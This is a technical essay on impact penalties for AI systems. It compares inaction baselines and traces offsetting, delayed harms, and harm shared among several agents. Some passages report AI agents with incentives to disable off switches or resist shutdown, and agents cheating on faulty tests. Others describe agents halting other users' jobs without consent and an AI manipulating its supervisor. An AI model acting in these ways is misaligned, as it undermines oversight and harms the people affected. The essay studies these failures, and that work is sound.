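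*(In)action rollouts* defines the rollout for any policy and applies the same policy in both branches. If that policy is the AI's own, the plants count as safe, because the AI goes on watering them after a single no-op, and tearing them up incurs the full penalty. But the AI can then reduce the penalty for a harm by already planning to cause it. Suppose its policy is to smash a safe vase at the first opportunity. In the baseline branch, it does nothing for one step and smashes the vase at the next. Smashing the vase now therefore brings the break forward by only one step, and the penalty for this new harm would be 0.01 instead of 1.

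Turner's proposal in the comments on Vika's post avoids this circularity by training a "dumber" policy to stand in for inaction, so that the comparison reflects what should normally happen. Such a policy could keep the car on the road and water the plants without including the AI's own plans. Somebody would have to decide what it covers. Unless it rescued vases from other people's belts, a vase on the belt would still break in the baseline, and the penalty for smashing it two steps early would still be about 2% of the penalty for a new harm.

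Richer rollouts are also harder to compute. In the same discussion, Krakovna pointed out that no-op rollouts need only a partial model of the environment that predicts what follows a no-op in each state. Simulating the AI's own policy requires a complete model.

Naiff and Goel consider judging a whole plan instead of a single action. The AI would choose its policy for the next N steps, and the penalty would compare the result with N steps of inaction. The jump and the landing could then belong to one plan. They note that this amounts to an initial inaction baseline that restarts every N steps, so the offsetting problem returns within each window, and the penalty misses effects that appear after the window. They regard some short-term offsetting as acceptable, and even useful.

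A short window would raise the penalty for speeding up a harm. If the penalty compares the two worlds at every step of a 20-step window, smashing a vase at the start incurs 10.9% of the penalty for a new harm if the vase had two steps left, 53% if it had ten, and the full penalty if it would have outlasted the window. An AI that waits until the last step of the window is penalized for only one step of difference, which is less than 5% of the full penalty, even if the vase would never have broken.

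## Does it matter whether the AI set the harm going itself?

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, whether the AI started the harm matters for one step at most. The comparison starts from the previous state, which contains no record of who brought it about. If a vase is moving towards the end of a conveyor belt, the AI receives the same penalties from then on whether a stranger put it there or the AI did a moment ago.

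Rollouts add one penalty for starting the process, at the step when the AI starts it. Suppose the AI takes a safe vase and places it two steps from breaking, which adds a penalty of 0.98. At the next step, the penalty is 0 for leaving the vase there and 0.01 for smashing it. The penalty for moving it back to safety is 0 if only losses count and 0.99 if all changes count, and the earlier 0.98 remains either way. The penalties at that next step would be the same if a stranger had put the vase there.

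A program can compute the stepwise baseline from the previous state alone, whatever path led there. Researchers usually want this feature, called the Markov property, and Vika lists it among the baseline's advantages. But it also means that the baseline can't reflect who started the harm, because only the path shows that.

### The open door

Krakovna and colleagues illustrated the problem in 2020 with an AI that has to go to a store. To leave the house it must open the front door, and if the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside and breaks it. Once outside, the AI can reach the store either way, but the vase survives only if the AI closes the door.

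The table gives the penalty for each move before discounting, counting only effects on the vase, with β = 1 and γ = 0.99. The figures are calculated from the published formulas because none of the paper's gridworlds included a door.

| Move | Stepwise, one step | Stepwise with rollouts | Initial inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the door | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Then leaves it open, and the vase breaks | 0 | 0 | 1 |
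| Reaches the store with the vase broken | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Or closes the door | 0 (1 if all changes count) | 0 (1 if all changes count) | 0 |
| Reaches the store with the vase whole | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With rollouts, the AI receives a penalty of 0.99 for opening the door, whether or not it later closes it, because the vase breaks in one simulated future and not in the other. If only losses count, closing the door doesn't change the total penalty, so the slightest inconvenience is enough to make the AI leave it open. If all changes count, closing the door is also penalized because it prevents a breakage that has become the default, and the discounted total rises from 0.99 to 1.98.

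The initial inaction baseline compares each state with one in which the AI is still at home and the vase is whole. Opening the door adds no penalty in itself. Leaving it open adds a discounted penalty of 1.97 by the time the AI reaches the store, and 99 if the episode never ends. Closing it adds no penalty, so the AI has a reason to close it.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* adopts the stepwise baseline partly because it does not penalize inaction. In the door example, this is a problem because the AI can leave the door open without penalty.

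### The red light

In the second case, a car earns a reward for driving from point A to point B along a straight road. Once it has accelerated, it keeps moving at a constant speed even when the AI takes a no-op. Partway along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. If the AI does nothing, the car runs the light and hits the pedestrian. To avoid this, the AI must brake, wait and accelerate again.

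With rollouts, the stepwise baseline penalizes the first acceleration by 0.99 if the collision is one no-op away. After that, running the light adds no penalty. Braking adds none either if only losses count, but it delays the reward, and each step of delay lowers the reward's value by 1%, so the AI runs the light. If all changes count, braking also adds a penalty of 1.

No value of β makes the AI both drive off and brake at the light. If β is large enough, the AI refuses to drive off at all, even if it could have stopped at the light, and with a smaller β it drives off and then has no reason to brake.

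In the initial inaction baseline, the car is still parked at A and the pedestrian is unharmed. Driving off and braking add no penalty for harm to the pedestrian, while running the light adds 1 at every step after the collision.

In the comments on Krakovna's post, Stuart Armstrong argued that the case shows why a penalty needs to represent what things mean to people, since a dead pedestrian is a disaster and a pigeon flying off the road is not. Krakovna replied that the baseline should encourage the AI to undo any delayed effect, and that the deviation measure should distinguish pedestrians from pigeons. In her view, reachability and attainable utility already do this, because hitting a pedestrian removes more options than startling a pigeon.

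### The unfinished power plant

The third case comes from Daniel Filan of the AXRP podcast. An AI is building a nuclear power plant and has finished everything except the safety features. The plant will soon start operating, and without those features it will release dangerous radiation. Krakovna agreed on the podcast that this is equivalent to the open-door case.

The plant example shows more clearly that the order of work matters. Suppose the reactor starts up ten steps after the AI finishes it, and the AI can add the safety features in a single step, either just before finishing the reactor or just after. The next table gives discounted totals for the radiation only, counted from the step in which the AI finishes the reactor.

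| Order of work | Stepwise with rollouts, only losses | Stepwise with rollouts, all changes | Initial inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety features, then reactor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reactor, then safety features | 0.90 | 1.81 | 0 |
| Reactor without safety features | 0.90 | 0.90 | 90.44 |

The first two rows end with the same safe plant, but only the initial inaction baseline gives them the same total. The stepwise penalty has some use here because it gives the AI a reason to build the safety features first. The AI has no such choice with the door, because it cannot close the door before opening it.

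The stepwise penalty also depends on what the AI knows when it acts. If its model wrongly predicts that the reactor is safe, the rollouts contain no leak, and the AI isn't penalized for finishing the reactor. If the AI discovers the danger a step later, the leak is already part of the default, so the AI isn't penalized for ignoring it either. The initial inaction baseline would still penalize the leak when it happened, whatever the AI had predicted.

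### Why the stepwise baseline cannot have it both ways

Krakovna's post presents these failures as a trade-off between catching delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting because whatever the AI has just done, such as taking a vase off the belt, becomes the new default. But a door the AI has opened also becomes part of the default, so the AI has no reason to close it.

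Whether undoing an effect is good depends on what the effect was for. The vase's safety was the purpose of the rescue, whereas the open door was only a means of getting to the store. Undoing either effect moves the world back towards what it would have been without the AI, so comparing states cannot distinguish the two cases. The stepwise baseline discourages offsetting in both cases, and the initial-inaction baseline allows it in both. The initial-state baseline correctly favors a closed door and a whole vase, because the world started that way, but it also rewards interference.

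Krakovna once considered the stepwise baseline the best choice. By 2020, she and her colleagues were recommending initial inaction, and she said on AXRP that she no longer thought the stepwise baseline was a good idea.

A commenter on her post suggested comparing the outcomes of both braking and doing nothing to the current state, in which the pedestrian is alive. Hitting the pedestrian would then count as the larger change. Turner liked this baseline but warned that it gives an AI a strong incentive to avoid being shut down, since the AI is currently running and shutdown would be a large change. Like the initial-state baseline, it would also penalize the AI when a stranger's vase fell off the belt.

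Another possibility is to refund the charge when the AI undoes the effect. Naiff and Goel describe a penalty of this kind, which Charlie Griffin and colleagues proposed in 2022. If d is the deviation from the baseline, the charge for each step is

γ · d(after the step) − d(before the step)

Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted total penalty is γᵀ times the final deviation. With the initial inaction baseline, the total is 0 for the AI that closes the door and 0.97 for the one that leaves it open. But if all changes count, putting a rescued vase back on the belt also reduces the AI's total penalty. Smashing a doomed vase early adds nothing to the total, provided the episode lasts until the vase would have broken anyway.

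The rollouts could also follow the AI's own plans, as Lindner and colleagues suggest for the branch after the AI's action. Opening the door would then bring no penalty if the AI planned to close it. But once outside, the AI could abandon the plan without being penalized, so the designer would need a way to hold it to the plan.

*Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, Armstrong's 2020 reply to Krakovna's post, describes a related conflict between an AI and its later self. A robot with an attainable-utility penalty earns a reward at a blue button, but the direct route is penalised because it changes how quickly the robot could reach a red one. The robot would accept a single penalty for blocking some of its own future moves, which it had no reason to make, because it could then walk to the blue button without further penalties. Armstrong found the same behaviour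 with all three baselines.

### Can a reward for the finished task solve the problem?

Krakovna's first remedy uses the initial inaction baseline, which encourages the AI to close the door, and rewards the AI in every state where the task remains done, which is meant to prevent bad offsetting. Lindner and colleagues object that this reward may lead the AI to accept other damage and gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and that some tasks have no finished state.

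The damage and shutdown objections both depend on how far the reward exceeds the penalty for the finished task. Suppose all changes count and the AI receives a penalty of 1 per step for a rescued vase. With a reward of 1.5 per step, the AI gains 0.5 for every step on which the vase stays safe. It would therefore accept up to 0.5 per step in penalties for other damage that it could not separate from the rescue. If shutdown stopped the reward, the AI would lose 50 over an endless future. With a reward of 1.01, the 0.5 falls to 0.01 and the 50 falls to 1.

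A careful designer could therefore weaken both objections considerably, but they would need to know in advance how large a deviation the finished task will cause. That may be possible for a vase, but a cure for cancer causes a deviation that keeps growing as patients live longer. Once the deviation exceeds the reward, the AI has a reason to undo its work.

The damage objection is much weaker if the penalty counts only losses. With γ = 1, rescuing the vase then incurs no penalty, so any positive reward is enough to keep it safe. But in the 2018 gridworlds, agents with an initial-inaction baseline and a losses-only reachability or attainable-utility penalty disabled their off switch. A continuing reward would give them another reason to disable it, so the shutdown objection is harder to answer than the damage objection.

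The objection about tasks without a finished state applies to some of these tasks more than others. An AI that earns a reward for each minute it keeps a room warm loses reward as soon as it lets the room cool, so it can't undo its work without giving up reward. But a robot that earns a reward for each parcel it delivers can collect the reward and then undo the delivery. Its designer could instead reward every step on which a parcel remains on the doorstep, but the robot would then gain by stopping people from taking their parcels inside.

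The same problem can arise with the vase. If the AI earns a reward for every step that the vase is whole, it has a reason to stop the owner from throwing it away. The formal definition of an interference incentive does not cover this incentive because it leaves out the task reward.

Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others, to separate good offsetting from bad. Under their rule, the AI should not undo consequences of reaching its goal, but it may undo anything else. This works for the door, because being at the store does not cause the door to be open. It works less well for the power plant, because if the goal is a working plant, the radiation leak is a consequence of the goal, just as the electricity is, and the rule would forbid the AI from undoing it.

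### Restarting the comparison after each reward

Krakovna's second remedy is to restart the run of no-ops whenever the AI receives a task reward. A summary of her post first described the rewarded state itself as the new baseline. She corrected this because a fixed state would act as a starting-state baseline.

Until the car reaches B, this method gives the same penalties as ordinary initial inaction. At B, the restart makes the injured pedestrian part of the new default. If the car hits the pedestrian at time 2 and arrives at time 3, the AI is penalized for only two steps, a discounted total of 1.97. Without the restart, the total over an endless future would have been 99. Collecting the reward quickly therefore reduces the penalty for any lasting harm done on the way.

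A delayed harm could go unpenalized. Suppose the AI reaches the store at time 3, but the wind doesn't knock over the vase until time 10. The vase then breaks in both the restarted baseline and reality, so the AI receives no penalty for leaving the door open.

For this reason, Krakovna's post says that the method still needs inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. A rollout at time 3 would compare the actual state with the old baseline, in which the vase never breaks. The penalty would be 0.93 if the AI had left the door open, because the vase would then break in seven steps, and 0 if the AI had closed it. Closing the door makes a difference here because the comparison comes at the end of the task, whereas the stepwise method makes its comparison when the door opens, before the AI can close it.

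With an inaction rollout, the penalty for a lasting harm is at most 1, so the designer would again have to multiply it by 100 to keep the same deterrent.

The method also depends on when the AI receives rewards. If it received a small reward for getting out of the house, the baseline would restart on the doorstep, with the door open. From then on, the AI would incur no penalty for leaving it open, as under the stepwise baseline. Krakovna's proposal rules out such intermediate rewards. The same problem arises in the power plant example if the AI receives its reward when the reactor is ready and discovers only afterwards that the plant is unsafe.

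### Taking over a moving car

Initial inaction can separate the AI's own harms from other people's only if the harm begins after the AI starts. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that takes over a moving car. If the handover happened just before the red light, the car would hit the pedestrian even if the AI did nothing from its first state, so the baseline would include the collision.

| When the AI starts | Runs the light | Brakes, only losses count | Brakes, all changes count |
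|---|---|---|---|
| Parked at A | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| One step before the collision | 0 | 0 | 100 |

These totals are discounted over an endless episode, starting from the AI's first step, and count only the pedestrian. The collision is the same in both rows, but after the handover the AI isn't penalized for it. If all changes count, the AI is penalized for saving the pedestrian. The human set the car moving, so in that sense the harm resembles a vase on a stranger's belt, but the AI is now driving and no one else can brake.

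An AI can also start an episode with a harm in progress that it caused itself. If a software update restarts it on the doorstep after it has opened the door, and its designers treat the restart as a new episode, the open door becomes part of the starting state. The baseline then treats the door the same way as if someone else had opened it.

A different default could avoid the problem in the car example. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy for a setting in which the AI can hand any decision to a human. Kosoy compares the AI's performance with that of an agent that always hands the decision over. An impact penalty with this baseline would compare running the light with what the human driver would have done, presumably braking. The AI would then be penalized for the collision even if it had taken over one step earlier. The designer would need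 a model of how the human would have driven, which is much harder to obtain than a model of what happens after a no-op.

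## What does joining in cost when several agents share the harm?

An AI that joins in a harm can receive no penalty or as large a penalty as for a new harm, depending on what the other agents do. On the conveyor belt, a push at the last step drew no penalty because the vase would have broken at that moment anyway. When several AIs pollute one lake, each of them can avoid a penalty for the same reason, because the others' waste is enough to kill the lake. If each AI is penalized separately against an inaction baseline, the group's total penalty for killing the lake may be a small fraction of what a single AI would receive for killing it alone.

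### Four ways of joining in

An AI can add to a harm that grows with each contribution, as when each unit of waste kills another fifth of a lake's fish. It can make the decisive contribution, without which the harm would not happen. It can make a redundant contribution to a harm that the other agents would cause at the same moment anyway. Or it can do the harm in place of another agent that would otherwise have done it.

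The table shows the extra penalty for joining in rather than standing by, as a share of the penalty for a new harm. These figures and all those for the lake below come from the published formulas with γ = 0.99, not from experiments.

| Way of joining in | Initial state | Initial inaction | Stepwise, one step | Stepwise with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing harm, where the AI's unit kills a fifth of the fish | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
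| Decisive contribution | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Redundant contribution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In another's place, two steps before the other would have acted | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |

The baselines give different penalties only when the AI does the harm in another agent's place. The one-step comparison gives the full penalty unless the other agent would have acted at that same step. The other methods penalize only how much sooner the AI made the harm happen. With rollouts, this penalty is γᵃ − γᵇ.

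The AI gets that lower penalty only if its model predicts that another agent would have caused the harm in its place. If the model treats the other agent as idle, the AI is penalized for a new harm. The AI can also escape the penalty wrongly, when the model predicts a replacement who would not have acted.

The deviation measure also affects whether a contribution counts as redundant. Relative reachability can treat every waste level as a separate state. If nobody can remove the waste, each extra unit makes the previous level unreachable, so the measure penalizes even a unit dumped into a dead lake. That penalty is likely to be small. If the lake's death rules out 500 states and a higher waste level rules out one, the penalty for the redundant unit is a five-hundredth of the penalty for killing the lake.

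### Five AIs and one lake

Suppose a lake dies permanently once it holds three units of waste, and five AIs each have one unit to dump. A dead lake counts as a deviation of 1 and a living one as 0, regardless of what the AI could still do about it. β is 1, and each AI's baseline replaces only that AI's actions with no-ops.

If all five AIs dump at once, the lake holds five units. Removing any one AI's unit would still leave four, enough to kill the lake, so it is dead in every AI's baseline as well as in reality. Each AI's penalty is therefore 0 under both inaction baselines, with or without rollouts.

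If only three AIs dump, any one of them could have saved the lake by holding back. Each gets a penalty for the full harm, so the penalties add up to three times the harm. That total is reasonable because a penalty has to deter each AI separately.

Suppose also that each AI earns a little by dumping, though less than the full charge. Then there are two outcomes in which no AI can do better by changing only its own choice. In one, two AIs dump, the other three hold back because a third unit would kill the lake, and the lake survives. In the other, all five dump and the lake dies, because each AI can join the other four without being charged.

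An AI's expected penalty for dumping therefore depends heavily on what it expects the others to do. If each of the other four dumps with probability p, its unit is decisive only when exactly two of them dump, which has probability 6p²(1 − p)². When p is 0.5, the expected penalty is 0.375. If each of the five is 90% likely to dump, the lake dies in 99% of cases, but the expected penalty for dumping is only about 0.05.

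If the five AIs instead take turns, each dumping one unit in its own step, the third unit kills the lake. The one-step comparison penalizes only the third AI, because the lake is still alive after the first two units and already dead when the last two arrive.

Rollouts spread the penalty over the first three AIs, but they also reduce it. If the first AI had not acted, the fourth AI's unit would have been the third to arrive, and the lake would have died one step later. The same is true of the second and third AIs, so each of the three is penalized only for making the lake die one step sooner.

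| Who dumps | One step, each AI | One step, group | Rollouts, each AI | Rollouts, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five AIs at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three AIs at once | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Five AIs, one per step | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.0098, 0.0099, 0.01, 0, 0 | 0.03 |
| Three AIs, one per step | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.98, 0.99, 1 | 2.97 |
| One AI dumping all five units | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These penalties are before discounting. With rollouts, the group of five receives a total penalty for killing the lake of about 0.03 times the penalty for one new harm. If only three AIs exist, nobody can replace one that holds back, and the group's total rises to 2.97. Adding a fourth polluter is enough to cut that total by a factor of a hundred, even though its own waste arrives after the lake is dead.

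The reduction in penalty depends on how soon the replacement would come. If the five AIs dump 100 steps apart, the group's total penalty with rollouts rises to 0.95, because each of the first three now makes the lake die 100 steps sooner.

The initial inaction baseline gives almost the same result. Over an endless episode, each of the first three AIs receives a penalty of 0.98 and the last two receive none, for a total of 2.94. A single AI that dumped the same five units, one per step, would receive a penalty of 98.01. With the initial-state baseline, each of the five AIs receives a penalty of 98.01, but an AI that holds back lowers its penalty by at most 0.98. It would lower its penalty far more by stopping the others, so this baseline again rewards interference, which in this case would save the lake.

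A single AI running all five outlets receives the full penalty because its no-op baseline contains no waste. Splitting the work among five AIs removes most of the penalty, even if all five are copies of the same model. The copies would probably all make the same choice, but in each copy's baseline the other four still dump waste.

A designer who controls all five AIs could use a joint no-op, comparing the real lake with one in which none of them acts. This restores the full penalty for the group. But if every AI is penalized whenever the lake dies, one that holds back while the other four dump still gets the same penalty. The joint penalty works best when one planner chooses all five policies, and the designer cannot apply it to AIs that belong to someone else.

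### A gap in the experiments

The best-known gridworlds for impact penalties do not test any of this. Sushi and Vase, by Krakovna and colleagues, and Interference and Offset, by Turner and colleagues, do not reward the agent for joining in a harm or speeding it up. An agent that smashed every doomed object could therefore get the same score as one that smashed none.

SafeLife is far more complex, but Wainwright and Eckersley included no tasks with several agents in its first version. They wrote that a full account of an agent's effects would need theories of causality and moral responsibility, which they left out of scope. Their test levels also fence in the spawners, which limits how much random growth can damage the green patterns.

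Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained agents on SafeLife with an attainable-utility penalty and one auxiliary goal. On levels with spawners, the penalized agent earned 111% of the reward of an agent without a penalty and caused 39% of its side effects. The study did not assume or model a second agent. Its safety score, like Wainwright and Eckersley's, is based on a comparison with an untouched board, so it could not have detected joining in. If random growth was about to wipe out a green pattern, an agent could destroy the pattern first and keep a perfect score.

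*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* does include a harm already in progress, with a person trapped in a water vat. The agent can smash the vat, which frees the person, or leave it alone. In one layout, the vat stood on the shortest path to the goal, and an agent without a side-effect penalty rescued the person at a rate of 0.987 just by taking that path. With the penalty, the rate fell to 0.003. Adding a reward based on the person's situation raised it to 0.998. The test shows that a penalty can discourage a rescue that requires breaking something. However, the agent cannot make the person's situation worse, so the test does not cover joining in.

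*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does not cover this case either. Its method takes an action's outcome and subtracts a multiple of the action's harm rate relative to a reference action. The designer can fix the reference action in advance or take it from a baseline policy. One example is the choice of treatment for a patient in the early stages of an illness, for whom surgery may do more damage than a less invasive treatment. Nobody else is causing the harm in that example.

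### Dividing one penalty among several robots

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) is the closest test of shared harm. It simulates robots that do little or no harm alone but cause harm together. In one setting, warehouse robots block a corridor by carrying large shelves through it at the same time. In another, underwater robots carry chemical samples past coral, which several robots together can damage.

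The penalty rises with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, so an eleventh robot in a corridor adds only a little to the harm done by ten. If the penalty for N robots is ln(N + 1), the total for eleven robots is 2.48, and removing one lowers it by 0.087. If each robot were penalized only for the reduction its own removal would bring, the eleven penalties would add up to 0.96, or 39% of the harm.

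Rustagi and Saisubramanian instead divide the whole penalty by blame. A central monitor, which already knows what counts as harm, calculates a weight for each robot:

weight = ½ · (worst possible penalty + current penalty − lowest penalty the robot could have brought about)

Each robot's share of the current penalty is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.)

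In the lake example, this means that agents no longer escape a penalty when their contributions are redundant. When all five AIs dump at once, none could have saved the lake alone, so each has a weight of ½ and receives a penalty of 0.2. When only three dump, each has a weight of 1 and receives a penalty of 0.25. But the two that held back still have a weight of ½, so each receives a penalty of 0.125 for a harm they did not contribute to.

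If four robots dump chemicals and one holds back, all five receive a penalty of 0.2, so the formula alone gives the fifth robot no reason to hold back. The method can still change that robot's behaviour, because it calculates the shares from the robots' original behaviour and attaches each share to the robot's own state, such as carrying chemicals near coral. A robot that avoids this state avoids the penalty, unless the method has also attached a penalty to the alternative.

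The researchers tried the blame method on two real robots making deliveries in a space where they could not avoid all harm. Robots that ignored side effects were in harmful states 40% of the time, compared with 10% for robots using the blame method. The figure was 39% for robots using difference reward, an older technique that compares the group's result with and without one agent.

That last figure is weak evidence against the no-op comparison. The researchers adapted the technique, and their published formula subtracts the highest penalty among the robot's alternatives, whereas a removal comparison would subtract the penalty without the robot. They also did not test relative reachability or attainable utility. All the robots belonged to one team, so the study did not address how much to penalize an AI for joining in harm caused by an agent outside its team.

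### Do present-day agents join in?

Three studies from 2026 suggest that groups of current AI agents behave in some of these ways, though none tests an impact penalty.

The clearest evidence that agents join in comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty and could be passed only by cheating. Their instructions forbade cheating, and they could report the fault instead. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Once the team's shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

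Marking a cheat as rejected did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Vaid considers that an accepted cheat might signal permission, and that any cheat might give agents working code to imitate. Both explanations may be true. Models also differed, with Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

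In the first round, 33% of team members cheated, although the record was still empty and they had no example to follow. They had been told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and Vaid traced the cheating to that sentence. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no agent's work carried a label. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds on the first problem. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Nobody cheated on a second problem.

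Whether an impact penalty would apply to a copied cheat depends on the harm it measures. If the harm is the number of faulty programs, each copy adds one and every baseline penalizes it. If the harm is that a release contains any faulty program, the first cheat may already cause it, in which case the inaction baselines don't penalize the rest.

Copying also raises the penalty for cheating first. If a cheater's six neighbours see no other cheat, and the cheater's example explains the whole gap between 44% and 2%, one cheat leads to about 2.5 more in the next round. Unlike the one-step comparison, rollouts add these copies to the first cheater's penalty if the AI's model predicts them. Each neighbour would still be penalised for its own cheat.

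A group can also do harm because each member leaves a problem to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety target and a cost target, but no program could meet both.

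With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Team members were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice the harm or try to fix it. Across the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage. The link was weaker in a second task, building a news recommender, and all the models came from one company.

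An inaction baseline would do little about this failure, because it adds no penalty when a programmer notices the missed patients and does nothing. But a single agent that builds and delivers the whole program would be penalized for any harm the program causes beyond what would have happened without it, because the agent's no-op world does not contain the program.

Srinivasan and colleagues got the most reliable results by making one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and having the manager write a shared safety document. Group chats and mutual reviews worked less reliably.

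*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) makes a comparison closer to that of five AIs with one AI running all five outlets. In four settings with a shared resource, either each user had a separate agent or all the users had a single coordinator. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, separate agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

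To deal with the shortage, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 never did. Episodes with this interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario, so it raised the group's total but harmed particular users.

As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. The lower scores therefore reflect idle agents as well as competition for the budget. The coordinator could also see every user's request, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing responsibility.

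Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead to the Claude teams, in some versions giving it the only tools that could change jobs. When they told the lead to rank jobs by value, the teams did better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users. Suppose one AI had similar control at the lake, where waste could reach the water only through a valve it operated. The lake would then survive in that AI's no-op world, so opening the valve for all five units would carry the same full penalty as a new harm.

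## Should an AI be charged for a harm that would have happened anyway?

The published argument for excusing harm that would have happened anyway is a good reason not to penalize an AI for letting it happen. The inaction baselines often also excuse an AI that does the damage itself, which the argument does not justify.

### The argument for the excuse

Krakovna and colleagues treat side effects as things the AI causes. Bad outcomes can follow when the AI does nothing, but in their view it does not cause them, so they are not side effects. A baseline that filters them out therefore removes the AI's incentive to interfere, without anyone having to decide whether the default outcome is good.

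Each step is plausible for an AI that does nothing. If a vase falls off a stranger's conveyor belt while the AI stands in a corner, the AI has not broken it. But the filter compares only outcomes, so if the vase would have fallen anyway, its loss doesn't count, even if the AI smashed it with a hammer. The AI would not have caused the breakage if it had done nothing, but it doesn't follow that it didn't cause the breakage that actually happened.

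A reader of Krakovna's 2020 post on baselines asked why an impact measure could not penalize an AI only for changing good default outcomes. If a car would hit a pedestrian unless the AI braked, for example, braking would carry no penalty. Krakovna answered that specifying what should happen usually requires human input for each environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid.

The reader still felt that killing someone by doing nothing was a special case. Krakovna replied that the word "killing" already implies responsibility, and asked whether the worry would remain if the case were described as someone dying while the AI did nothing. She compared an inactive AI to one that was never deployed, and said the AI is not responsible if someone dies in the meantime.

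That comparison suits a robot that happens to be in the same room as the belt, but it is less convincing when the AI has taken over someone's job. If a hospital had not installed an AI to watch its heart monitors, a nurse would have watched them, so an idle AI leaves the patients worse off than no AI.

### Turner's dilemma

It can also be unclear who is responsible for a harm, because people respond to what an AI does. In Turner's example, an AI could cause a forest fire in California by lighting it, persuading someone else to light it, unintentionally provoking someone into lighting it, or starting a long chain of events that ends in a fire. Turner doubted that the AI's responsibility would differ between these cases if it could foresee everything, since each fire happens only if the AI acts.

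If an AI is penalised for everything other people do, it can reduce the penalty by controlling them. Turner called such an AI "clingy". If it isn't penalised for other people's choices, it can threaten or manipulate people into doing the damage for it. He suspected that no concise rule could avoid both problems without difficult value judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

Krakovna was not sure that a penalty for people's reactions would lead the AI to control people. Freezing people in place would itself be a large effect, so the AI might learn to avoid undue influence instead. Turner still worried about plans in which the AI restricts people's reactions in advance.

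Three test cases from Daniel Filan help show how the baselines differ. In Sushi, an AI is folding laundry while its owner eats sushi in the kitchen, and it should keep folding. In Pink Car, an AI paints a car pink as asked, and the owner is about to notice and post about it online. The AI should not trick the owner into missing the change. In Coercing Impact, the AI could best achieve its goal with nanobots that eat the world, but making a tasty sandwich would be almost as good. It should make the sandwich without releasing nanobots or talking people into building them.

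The next table applies the definitions of the baselines to these cases.

| Comparison | Reason to stop the diner? | Reason to trick the car's owner? | Penalty for talking people into building nanobots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | yes | yes | yes |
| Initial inaction | no | yes | yes |
| Stepwise inaction, one step | no | no | no |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | no | only as part of the original plan | yes, if the AI predicts the result |

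Under the initial inaction baseline, the AI has a reason to leave events alone only if it has not influenced them. If the AI's actions lead to a car being pink and the owner posts about it, the post counts as a deviation, because nobody would have posted about a pink car if the AI had done nothing. Under the stepwise-inaction baseline, people's reactions become part of the default as soon as the AI has acted. This removes the AI's reason to control those reactions, but it also removes the penalty for manipulating people. Inaction rollouts add a penalty when the AI speaks, but afterwards the AI has no reason to stop the people it has persuaded.

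Filan thought most published methods would handle both Sushi and Coercing Impact. He worried more about a case where an AI learns that its supervisor will probably ask for a new ice age tomorrow. The AI could manipulate the supervisor this evening into asking it to set the table for lunch instead. Filan believed every published method would fail this test in its default form. When a commenter suggested that stepwise inaction would pass, Filan first disagreed, then withdrew his reason.

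Turner's attempt to separate an AI's effects from other people's compares events instead of states, which has an unexpected advantage for harms already in progress. If an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, the AI avoids a penalty for damage only if it causes the same damage to the same objects, in the same way and at the same time step, as the asteroid would. Turner concluded that the impending impact would give the AI no incentive to do extra damage.

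On the conveyor belt, this rule would give the full penalty for speeding up the harm, because a vase that breaks at time 1 does not match one that breaks at time 3. Rescue would bring no penalty, because it adds no breakage. The rule would also penalise harmless changes in timing, such as a dish of sushi arriving one step early. It relies on the AI predicting everyone's behaviour perfectly, and it still lets the AI cause damage through other people.

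### Pre-emption and overdetermination

Researchers who study causation have long dealt with harms that another cause would have produced anyway. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) distinguishes two patterns. In overdetermination, several causes operate together and each would have been enough on its own, as when two people fire fatal shots at the same moment. In pre-emption, one cause produces the outcome and prevents another from operating.

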